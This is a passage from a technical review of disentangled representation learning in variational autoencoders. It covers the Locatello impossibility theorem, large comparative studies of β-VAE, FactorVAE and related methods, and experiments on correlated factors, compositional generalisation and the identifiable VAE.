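Only dSprites clearly supports the argument for penalising total correlation separately. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which both do so, have higher disentanglement scores and much lower reconstruction errors there than β-VAE. On Shapes3D, β-VAE has the highest score and the highest error of the three, but the differences in score are about as large as the standard deviations. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, β-VAE has the lowest reconstruction error of the three. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Xiao and Wang also report a modularity score, and β-VAE has the highest of the three on dSprites. Their variant of the VAE has lower reconstruction errors than all three methods on every dataset, but its disentanglement score on dSprites, 0.685, is below those of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

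Kumar and colleagues reported that DIP-VAE disentangled better than β-VAE, with image quality close to that of an ordinary VAE. Kim and Mnih left DIP-VAE out of their experiments because they could not find enough detail in the paper, or any public code, to reproduce the results. Francesco Locatello and colleagues published a much larger study than any of these in 2019, covering about 12,000 models.

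### bfVAE and the 2026 comparison

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine the capacity target with the total-correlation penalty. Their loss, called bfVAE, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,\big|\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) - C\,\big| + \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z),$$

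averaged over the data, with $C$ rising from zero during training. Setting γ and $C$ to zero gives β-VAE, and setting β to one and $C$ to zero gives FactorVAE. The capacity target limits how much information the latents carry, while the last term affects how they share it.

Lang and colleagues' comparison is not independent, because they were testing their own method, bfVAE. They compared it with an ordinary VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, but not with β-TCVAE. Two datasets were simulated from factor analysis, a linear model in which each measurement is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise. FA15 has 15 measurements and four factors, and FA100 has 100 and six. The real datasets were measurements of white wine, football statistics from the 2018 World Cup, gene activity in tumours, MNIST's handwritten digits and CelebA's photographs of faces. They trained each model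 ten times, or five times for CelebA.

The table gives the average reconstruction error on test data and the largest number of informative latents in any run. A latent counts as informative if its average KL divergence from the prior is clearly above zero.

| | bfVAE | FactorVAE | β-VAE | VAE | DIP-VAE-I | DIP-VAE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA15, error | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.64 | 2.18 | 1.70 | 2.36 |
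| FA15, latents (4 factors) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| FA100, error | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.56 | 1.35 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| FA100, latents (6 factors) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| MNIST, error | 3.10 | 3.46 | 5.11 | 3.28 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| MNIST, latents | 7 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| CelebA, error | 11.07 | 10.36 | 19.58 | 10.16 | 10.21 | 10.21 |
| CelebA, latents | 14 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Lang and colleagues treat the number of informative latents as the number of factors recovered. bfVAE matches the true number on both simulated datasets, but so does the ordinary VAE. The count also doesn't show whether each latent represents one factor, since four thoroughly mixed latents would give the same count as four separate ones. (For DIP-VAE-II on FA15, a second analysis by Lang and colleagues gives three latents instead of four.) Kim and Mnih's score is more informative here. On FA15, bfVAE scored 0.99,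 compared with 0.90 for FactorVAE and 0.89 for β-VAE. On FA100, β-VAE scored 0.77 and every other method scored at least 0.99, so that dataset hardly distinguishes between the others.

Reconstruction with bfVAE is good but not always the best. Lang and colleagues write that bfVAE has a substantially lower error than all its competitors on the simulated data, but in their own figures β-VAE has a lower error on FA15 and varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.29. β-VAE also has the lowest error on the wine and football data. On the tumour data bfVAE has the highest error, about 0.3% above that of the ordinary VAE, which is the next highest. On CelebA all the methods except β-VAE reconstruct better than bfVAE. bfVAE should have some advantage anyway, because it has three settings to tune and includes three of its competitors (the ordinary VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE)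 as special cases.

On FA15, the β-VAE's error is unexpectedly low, at less than a third of the ordinary VAE's, whereas a larger β usually increases the error. A β below one would explain this, and the definition in Lang and colleagues allows any value from zero upwards. In the two-direction example, β = 0.5 reduces the total squared error from 2 to 1. A β below one would also fit the three surplus latents on FA100, since a weak penalty lets latents stay in use for little benefit. On CelebA, by contrast, the β-VAE has a single informative latent and nearly twice the ordinary VAE's error, as one would expect from a penalty so strong that almost every direction falls below the threshold.

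## The impossibility theorem and the 12,000-model study

Linear ICA can recover independent factors as long as at most one is Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this guarantee does not hold when the decoder can be nonlinear. They then trained more than 12,000 models to see how β-VAE and five related methods behave in practice.

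### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to two or more latents whose joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the set of possible latent values onto itself for which the new latents $f(z)$ have the same distribution as $z$ and every derivative $\partial f_i(u)/\partial u_j$ is nonzero almost everywhere. Changing any one of the old latents therefore changes all of the new ones. Locatello and colleagues call two such sets of latents completely entangled.

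The proof builds $f$ in five steps:

1. Replace each latent by its percentile, $g_i(z_i) = P(Z_i \le z_i)$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, to each coordinate. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are again independent standard Gaussians.
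4. Apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate, which makes them uniform.
5. Apply the inverse of each $g_i$, which restores the original distribution.

If $t_i$ stands for the first two steps together, then

$$f_i(u) = t_i^{-1}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j(u_j)\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} = A_{ij}\,\frac{t_j'(u_j)}{t_i'(f_i(u))}.$$

Every $t_i$ is an increasing function of a single latent, so the derivative could be zero only if $A_{ij}$ were zero. For any number of latents $d$, a suitable matrix is $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where the first entry of $v$ is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the others are $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and ½ gives a different map.

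Suppose, for example, that the position and size of the white square are independent and uniform, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that $A$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. Two images with the same position but different sizes then receive these new latents:

| Position, size | As Gaussians | After rotation | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, −0.91 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 0.90, 0.90 | 1.28, 1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.50 |

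Only the size differs between the two images, but both new latents change. Over the whole dataset, the new latents are still uniform and independent. A decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ and then draws the square generates the same images with the same probabilities.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that when the decoder may be any function, the distribution of the images alone cannot guarantee that a method's latents match the true factors. Suppose the latents match the factors of one model perfectly. Another model generates the same distribution of images from factors that are completely entangled with those latents, so we cannot tell from the images which model produced them.

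Locatello and colleagues stress that success is still possible in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that unsupervised methods need inductive biases, meaning anything that favours one solution over another apart from fit to the data. A restriction on the model could by itself make every run return the same latents, which is statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability, where those latents also match the true factors, requires the restriction to be true of the data as well.

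There are still three ways around the theorem: restricting the decoder, using data with more structure, such as successive video frames, or supplying labels. Linear ICA restricts the decoder, as does a 2026 proposal that constrains how latents change the output. The theorem covers only factorised priors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others.

The basic obstacle had been known since 1999, when Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that nonlinear ICA does not have a unique solution in general. Locatello and colleagues describe their main contribution as explicitly constructing completely entangled latents.

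Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, describe the same construction: make the factors Gaussian, rotate them, and map the results to any independent distribution. They add that the new decoder need not be more complex than the original, so a preference for simple decoders would not always select the true factors. The exception they name is an affine decoder, a linear map plus a constant. It cannot absorb the nonlinear steps, and the problem reduces to ordinary ICA. Dai and Wipf also give an example with only four face images and two codes of two binary digits each:

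| Face | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Old woman | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| Young man | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Old man | 1 1 | 1 0 |

If the four faces are equally common, both codes have a total correlation of zero. In the first code, one digit stands for gender and the other for age. In the second, changing only the first digit turns the young woman into the old man. Without labels, the images give no reason to prefer the first code.

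The theorem does not determine how a VAE behaves, because the encoder's uncorrelated noise, the architecture and the training procedure can all favour some axes over others. Experiments are needed to test whether those axes match the true factors.

### The design of the study

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods. For each one they varied a single setting, the strength of the penalty:

| Method | Setting | Values |
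|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Final capacity $C$, in nats | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | $\lambda_{od}$ | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The study trained six methods at six strengths each, with 50 seeds per combination on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, adds an eighth dataset, MPI3D, which contains images of a robot arm. The same calculation then gives 14,400 models, consistent with the paper's stated total of over 14,000.

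The original seven datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and three harder versions of dSprites, in which the shapes have random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The conference paper uses six disentanglement scores, including Kim and Mnih's score, the mutual information gap, DCI and a modularity score. The journal version adds a seventh, the interventional robustness score, which measures how far a latent moves when factors other than its own change.

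All models had ten latents, the same convolutional architecture, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. This makes the comparison fair but narrow. Chen and colleagues had found that FactorVAE did poorly with fully connected networks, and a study with one architecture cannot test for such effects. The batches were also much smaller than the 2,048 images originally used for β-TCVAE, although Chen and colleagues had reported that small batches did little harm. Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance and acknowledge that another range might have favoured particular methods. Their largest β was 16, whereas Burgess and colleagues had used 150 for their moving dot.

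### Loss, penalty strength and seed

No method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues used linear regression to predict each disentanglement score on each dataset. On average, the choice of loss alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and loss and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. On Cars3D, a good run with a bad penalty strength often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength.

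These averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table averages the published percentages over the six scores.

| Dataset | Explained by loss | Explained by loss and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |

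Locatello and colleagues conclude that the loss matters less than the penalty strength and the random seed. That fits the results on Noisy-dSprites and Shapes3D well, but on SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites the loss explains most of the variance. The share of variance each factor explains also depends on the study design, since a wider range of penalty strengths would probably have made strength look more important.

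The journal version repeats the figures of 37% and 59% in its text, but the results in its own table average about 43% and 64%. The older figures hold only without the new dataset and the new score.

Such large differences between seeds are strong evidence against statistical identifiability in practice, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments but with far more models. They do not confirm the theorem, because it concerns solutions that fit equally well, and some of the low-scoring runs may have stopped at one that fits worse.

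### Sampled latents and mean latents

The total-correlation penalties act on sampled latents, which include the encoder's noise. After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the encoder's means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the sampled latents and the means by fitting a Gaussian to each, using 10,000 images.

For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of the sampled latents but substantially increased that of the means. The increase for the means was milder with FactorVAE. With DIP-VAE-I, the total correlation of the means stayed low throughout, as expected, because the method directly penalises their covariance.

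Noise explains how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Consider two latents whose sampled values have variance 1, part of it from the means and the rest from independent noise. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. These invented numbers show the effect:

| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.9 | 0.2 |
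| Correlation of the means | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of the sampled latents | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Total correlation of the means | 0.020 nats | 0.223 nats |
| Total correlation of the sampled latents | 0.016 nats | 0.007 nats |

The strong penalty adds so much noise that the sampled latents look nearly independent, although their means depend on each other more than before. A low total correlation during training therefore does not guarantee that the means, which people later use as the latents, are independent.

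A fitted Gaussian captures only linear dependence, so Locatello and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between pairs of latents. They found largely the same pattern, except that DIP-VAE-I no longer did well. The mutual information between its latents rose as the penalty grew, which they attribute to the term that holds the variance of the means at one.

### Choosing a model without labels

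Some of the 12,600 models did separate the factors well, but someone with only unlabelled data would need a way to recognise them. Locatello and colleagues first looked for a penalty strength that works well everywhere and found none. They then checked whether quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE loss or the total correlation, predict the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern across datasets.

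In their last test, they chose the method and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and transferred them to another. They picked the setting with the highest score for one seed and compared it, on a new seed, with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well.

| Score and dataset used for the choice | Conference paper | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
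| Same score, same dataset | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same dataset | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different dataset | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Only the first row is clearly better than a coin toss, which would give about 50%, and it requires labels for the dataset in question. Even with a good setting, one still has to choose between seeds. The journal version mentions a heuristic that Sunny Duan and colleagues proposed in 2019, which favours settings whose results are stable. Stability is evidence only of statistical identifiability, so the heuristic could still select a setting in which every run returns the left and right edges of the square.

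Different scores can rank the same models differently. The journal version shows two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one varies their latents. The FactorVAE has a mutual information gap of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.77, while the DIP-VAE-I has 0.33 and 0.94. The mutual information gap measures only compactness, whereas DCI disentanglement penalises a latent that mixes several factors. The different rankings would fit DIP-VAE-I's tendency to split a factor across several latents.

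### Learning from few examples

Researchers had often argued that disentangled latents should let a later model learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the latents. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees), with training sets of 10 to 10,000 examples. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000.

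Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where models with a high DCI score or mutual information gap were more efficient with a boosted-tree classifier. Accuracy itself rose with most scores on the dSprites datasets and to some degree on Shapes3D, but the link was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. According to the study, some scores may partly measure how much information the latents contain, which would raise accuracy whether or not the factors are separate.

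The efficiency ratio can also be high when accuracy is low. A representation that supports 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 31% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.97, while one that goes from 60% to 90% has a ratio of only 0.67. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on Scream-dSprites for this reason. The negative result is also limited to the task of predicting factors, and to models that mostly failed to separate them. The journal version cites later work on fairness and visual reasoning as compelling evidence that some forms of disentanglement are useful.

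### Correlated factors

In all of these datasets the factors are independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied correlated factors in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Their opening example is a set of pictures of people in which taller people tend to have longer feet. We can still imagine changing a person's foot length without changing their height, so we might want a separate latent for each.

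They trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. The pairs included object size and camera angle in Shapes3D, and orientation and horizontal position in dSprites. They drew the two factors from

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(c_1 - \alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

so that most images lie near a straight line, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The values of $\sigma$ were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the factors' range, with uncorrelated data for comparison. For each version they trained the same six methods with six penalty strengths and five seeds, or 180 models.

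The methods generally failed to separate the correlated factors. Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between object size and camera angle, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors across two latents. One latent followed the direction in which size and angle change together, and the other followed the smaller variation across that direction. Träuble and colleagues also report that the models could handle combinations of factors absent from training, despite the mixed latents.

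They prove that the likelihood favours this outcome. If the prior is a product and the true factors are dependent, a model can match the data distribution only with entangled latents. If each independent latent controlled one factor, the factors in the generated images would also be independent, unlike those in the data. For example, a model with separate latents for height and foot length would generate too many tall people with small feet.

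For example, two Gaussian factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of $-\tfrac12\ln(1 - 0.64)$, or 0.51 nats. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a scaled sum with variance 1.8 and a scaled difference with variance 0.2, which are independent. FactorVAE with γ = 40 would add about 20 nats to the loss if the encoder's latents were the true factors, and nothing if they were the scaled sum and difference. The true representation has the same penalty as infinitely many others when the factors are independent, but a higher penalty than a representation like this one when they are correlated, and increasing γ widens the difference.

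The correlation may even lead models trained from different seeds to learn the same wrong axes. In the linear VAE model, unequal variances give the loss a single best pair of axes, which here are the sum and the difference. If β times the decoder variance lies between 0.2 and 1.8, the variance of the difference is below the threshold for keeping a latent in use, and only one latent, for overall size, remains.

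### Repairs and alternatives

Träuble and colleagues report two remedies. One is to use a small number of labels to correct the latents after training. A few labels are plausibly enough when only two latents mix two factors. If the mixture is linear, it can be undone with a two-by-two matrix and two offsets, which three suitable labelled images determine if there is no noise.

The other remedy, Ada-GVAE, trains on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, without labels for which ones. It estimates from the encoder's outputs which latents have changed, and averages the two encoder distributions for each of the others. Successive frames of a moving robot arm could supply such pairs. Träuble and colleagues note that pairs may be impossible to obtain for attributes such as a person's sex or race, which matter most in fairness applications.

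The independence penalty fails when the factors are correlated, even if every factor is labelled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) considers this case, with each factor assigned its own block of latents and training that minimises the mutual information between blocks. In the Gaussian example, height and foot length share 0.51 nats of information, so a block that determines height and another that determines foot length must share at least that much. The penalty can therefore reach zero only if the blocks lose information about the factors.

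The paper instead proposes minimising conditional mutual information, the dependence between latents that remains once the value of a factor is known. Suppose one latent is height plus a little independent noise, and another is foot length plus noise. Among people of the same height, the first latent varies only through its noise and carries no information about the second, so the correct representation incurs no penalty. If the latents were instead the sum and difference of these two, they would still depend on each other at a fixed height, because both vary with foot length. The paper reports that representations trained with this objective remain robust when the correlation changes, but conditioning on a factor requires labels for it.

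Karsten Roth and colleagues proposed a weaker condition in 2023 that needs no labels. Their penalty requires only that every combination of the latents' values be possible, however rare. Correlated factors can satisfy this condition, so the penalty no longer pushes the model away from the true factors. The penalty alone does not avoid the ambiguity in the theorem, because the map $f$ sends the set of possible latent values onto itself. If the true factors allow every combination, the entangled latents do as well.

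## Tests of reasoning and generalisation

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between disentanglement and learning from few examples, but they tested only how well factors could be predicted. Other groups have set harder tasks, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "better performance" can mean three different things.

Suppose a network receives the latents of the white-square images and has to learn from labelled examples whether the square touches the right-hand border. Its *accuracy* is the share of correct answers it gives, after training with plenty of labels, on new images drawn in the same way as the training images. Its *sample efficiency* is higher the fewer labels it needs to reach that accuracy. Its *compositional generalisation* is its performance on combinations of factor values that never occurred in training, such as large squares on the right when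 all the large squares in training were on the left.

Disentanglement should have little effect on accuracy, because a flexible network with enough labels can learn to undo any reversible mixing of the factors. It could improve sample efficiency by removing the need to learn this inversion, although the most convenient latents depend on the task. For the border question, for example, a single latent for the right edge is better than separate latents for position and size. Disentanglement might also help with compositional generalisation, if a network that has learned what each latent means can handle any combination of them.

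### Abstract visual reasoning

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) tested reasoning with puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of IQ test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from six candidates. One to three factors stay constant within each row. For example, the walls might be red throughout the top row and green throughout the middle row. If both pictures in the bottom row have blue walls, the answer must have blue walls too. To make the wrong candidates plausible, van Steenkiste and colleagues changed the correct picture's irrelevant factors and one relevant factor until the pattern no longer held.

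"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" trained 360 encoders on modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. For each dataset, it used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty strengths per method and five seeds per strength. It then trained ten reasoning networks for each encoder, 3,600 in total, and gave them the encoder's latents instead of the pictures.

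The gain appeared early in training. Up to 20,000 steps, puzzle accuracy correlated strongly with Kim and Mnih's score and with the older classifier score of Higgins and colleagues, slightly less with DCI, and only weakly with the mutual information gap. By 100,000 steps, accuracy no longer correlated strongly with any disentanglement score, and reconstruction error predicted it much better. Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that the scores that best predicted accuracy early on mostly measure modularity rather than compactness.

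Every step used 32 newly generated puzzles, so the early phase of 20,000 steps used 640,000 labelled examples and the full run used 3.2 million. The result therefore concerns sample efficiency, but with far more labels than the few hundred that someone might collect by hand. It provides no evidence about compositional generalisation, because the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles.

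It is also unclear whether disentanglement itself improved reasoning, because the experimenters chose the method, penalty strength and seed, and only measured disentanglement afterwards. Encoders with high scores may also have kept more information about the factors, which would help the reasoning network however the latents were arranged. Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They report that a representation's informativeness predicts performance on such tasks better than its disentanglement does, and that the correlation between informativeness and disentanglement explains the earlier findings.

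Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that disentanglement predicted early accuracy on the puzzles much better than reconstruction error did. This is some evidence that the arrangement of the latents matters, and not only the information they contain. But reconstruction error is a poor measure of information about factors, because losing a factor that affects only a few pixels hardly raises it, even if the puzzle's answer depends on that factor. A cleaner comparison would rotate the latents of a single encoder, which changes their arrangement but not their information.

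*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D puzzles with Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images, and again found a benefit only with small samples. The result does not settle the dispute, because better reasoning was associated with low reconstruction loss. A low loss can indicate good disentanglement under this kind of training, but it can equally indicate a more informative encoder.

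### Withheld combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested compositional generalisation by removing images from the training set and asking the trained models to reconstruct them. They used three levels of difficulty:

| Withheld from training | dSprites | Shapes3D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | Small ellipses at the bottom right, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees | Cylinders of one size and orientation, with object, floor and wall colours all in the upper half of the hue range | Mostly successful |
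| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares in the right half | Oblong objects with colours in the upper half of the hue range | Failed |
| Part of one factor's range | All shapes in the right half | Floors with colours in the upper half of the hue range | Failed |

In the middle row, the training data had squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so a model that combined shape and position freely should have succeeded. The last row tests extrapolation, because the training data had no shapes on the right, and separate latents don't obviously help with that.

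Montero and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, whose disentanglement scores varied widely. The scores did not affect which tests the models passed, but they did affect how the models failed. When a test called for a square on the right, models with mixed latents tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with higher scores drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

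A further experiment by Montero and colleagues avoids the problem of cause and effect because it sets the disentanglement directly. They removed the encoder and gave the true factors to a decoder, so its input was perfectly disentangled. This decoder had a lower average error than the full models, but it still could not draw the withheld combinations. Perfectly disentangled input is therefore not sufficient for compositional generalisation, at least with the decoders they tried.

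They also trained models to recombine features of two pictures. Given the pictures and an instruction such as "shape", the model should output the first picture with the shape from the second. With only one combination withheld, the disentanglement score was 0.96 and the error was lower on the withheld images (13.7) than on the training images (36.6). With a pair of values withheld, the score was 0.71 and the error was much higher on the withheld images (346) than on the training images (50).

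A decoder can draw the wrong picture even when the latents are right, and many later tasks use only the latents. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) therefore examined the encoder in *Lost in Latent Space*. They again withheld squares on the right, along with similar pairs in Shapes3D and MPI3D, and selected models with disentanglement scores typically above 0.95. For the withheld images, the latents moved towards the values of combinations seen in training. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factors made the same kind of error. A high disentanglement score on familiar images therefore does not guarantee that the latents keep their meaning on unfamiliar ones.

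*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar failure in classification. Classifiers that had to identify new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes from the latents were often no better than chance. Linear classifiers did worse, which makes it unlikely that the more flexible classifiers had just learned a false association between shape and size.

### When new combinations succeed

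The models in *Lost in Latent Space* did handle some withheld pairs, such as warm floor colours with cold wall colours in Shapes3D. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each colour from its own part of the image. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive, and argue that a model must learn how they combine as well as how to recognise each one. The white square's position and size are also interactive, because whether a pixel is white depends on both.

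Interaction explains many of the failures, but perhaps not all. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions also jointly determine the same pixels, yet one model placed circles correctly in a central region that was empty in its training images. The same kind of model failed when the dataset contained two shapes and only one was missing from the centre.

A larger benchmark by Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, compared 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. The models had to predict the factors of an image after training on about 30% of each dataset, with combinations of factors systematically withheld. On Shapes3D, they handled new combinations fairly well. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset's objects stay in fixed places and most of its factors are colours. Performance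 fell much further on MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm. Schott and colleagues did not withhold combinations involving shape, so the benchmark does not test the kind of factor pair that caused the failures above.

Across the VAE-based and weakly supervised models, DCI disentanglement correlated with performance (0.63), although the correlation varied between datasets and tests. These models did worse overall than networks trained directly with labels. Schott and colleagues calculated the DCI score from latents for both the training and the test images, so a model whose encoder fails on new combinations should tend to have both a lower score and lower accuracy. This would produce a correlation even if disentanglement during training made no difference.

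They then replaced the encoder with an ideal one that returned the true factors up to a signed permutation, even for the test images. Prediction became almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. This is compatible with the failure of the decoder that received the true factors, because a network can predict the factors from correct latents just by matching each latent to its factor, whereas to draw an image it must know how the factors combine. The remaining difficulty for prediction is to build an encoder that still works on unseen combinations. Schott and colleagues point out that the guarantees of identifiability theorems hold only for the training distribution, so the theorems do not provide such an encoder.

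### Simulated and real robot images

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) separated failures of the encoder from failures of the network that uses its latents. Their dataset contains one million simulated images of a robot finger and a coloured cube, with seven factors: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They also took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

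One study trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs gave highly disentangled latents. Separate models, called predictors, then learned to read the factors from the latents. The study tested them on cube colours absent from the predictors' training data and measured their error on the other factors.

| Test images | Familiar to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
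|---|---|---|
| Simulated, colours new to the predictor only | Yes | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| Simulated, colours new to both | No | Weaker, but still noticeable for boosted trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

The first row is what we would expect if changing the colour does not affect the latents for joint angles and cube position. Boosted trees benefit most because they split the data on one latent at a time, whereas a neural network can learn to combine several. The encoder had already seen all the colours, so this tests how well the predictor generalises. The result agrees with the near-perfect one for Schott and colleagues' ideal encoder.

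These results are also correlations. Models trained on pairs received extra information and also had the highest scores, so part of the link may come from the training method rather than from the latents being separate. Dittadi and colleagues provide better causal evidence for the effect of noise. They added noise to the input images for half the models and balanced every other setting between the two halves. Noise significantly reduced the error when the images were new to the encoder and had no effect otherwise. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis. The evidence that noise improves transfer to the real robot is therefore stronger than the evidence that disentanglement does.

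### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the earlier conclusion that separate latents are not enough, and looks more at how the rest of the network uses them. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gave networks fully factorised inputs and found that they often still failed on new combinations. The networks memorised training examples and superimposed them instead of combining the factors. Forcing them to render the latents in pixel space helped.

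*Independent Density Estimation* (2025) also starts from fully disentangled inputs and leaves some combinations out of training. Its method generalised better to the omitted combinations than a small model in the style of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Both methods began with equally disentangled inputs, so the difference must come from what each method did with them.

The clearest recent evidence for separation comes from *FlowComposer* (2026), which studies the recognition of unfamiliar pairs of attributes and objects in pictures. Removing the component that separates attribute features from object features lowered both performance scores on all the datasets. This is a direct intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, even with the component, the object features still contained information about attributes, and vice versa. The experiment therefore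 supports encouraging separation, but it cannot show what complete separation would achieve. On some datasets, suppressing the shared information too strongly also seemed to remove useful cues.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues theoretically that, under its assumptions, a model that handles every combination perfectly must have a representation that is a sum of separate components, one for each concept. This is compatible with the failures above, since such a structure can be necessary without being sufficient. The requirement is also weaker than one factor per latent, because perpendicular components stay perpendicular under any rotation.

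*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositionality an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes it as unclear. The second paper focuses on interacting factors, where existing methods perform worst.

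## Priors that supply identifiability

A fixed factorised prior cannot identify the true factors by itself, so several methods add information about how the latents vary. This information comes from a second observed variable, pairs of related images, clusters in the data or labels.

### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proposed the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It needs a second observation $u$ for every input $x$, such as a class label or the time segment in which $x$ was recorded. The model assumes that the latents are independent given $u$, while the distribution of each latent may change with $u$. The prior becomes $p(z|u) = \prod_i p(z_i|u)$, and a network or look-up table learns its parameters together with the encoder and decoder. The loss is

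$$\mathcal{L}(x,u) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,u)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,u)\,\|\,p(z|u)\big).$$

The decoder does not receive $u$, so $u$ can affect the output only through the latents. Averaged over the data, the KL term is $I(x;z|u)$ plus the average divergence of $q(z|u)$ from $p(z|u)$. The first part penalises only information about $x$ that $u$ does not already provide. The second penalises dependence between latents within each segment, not across the whole dataset.

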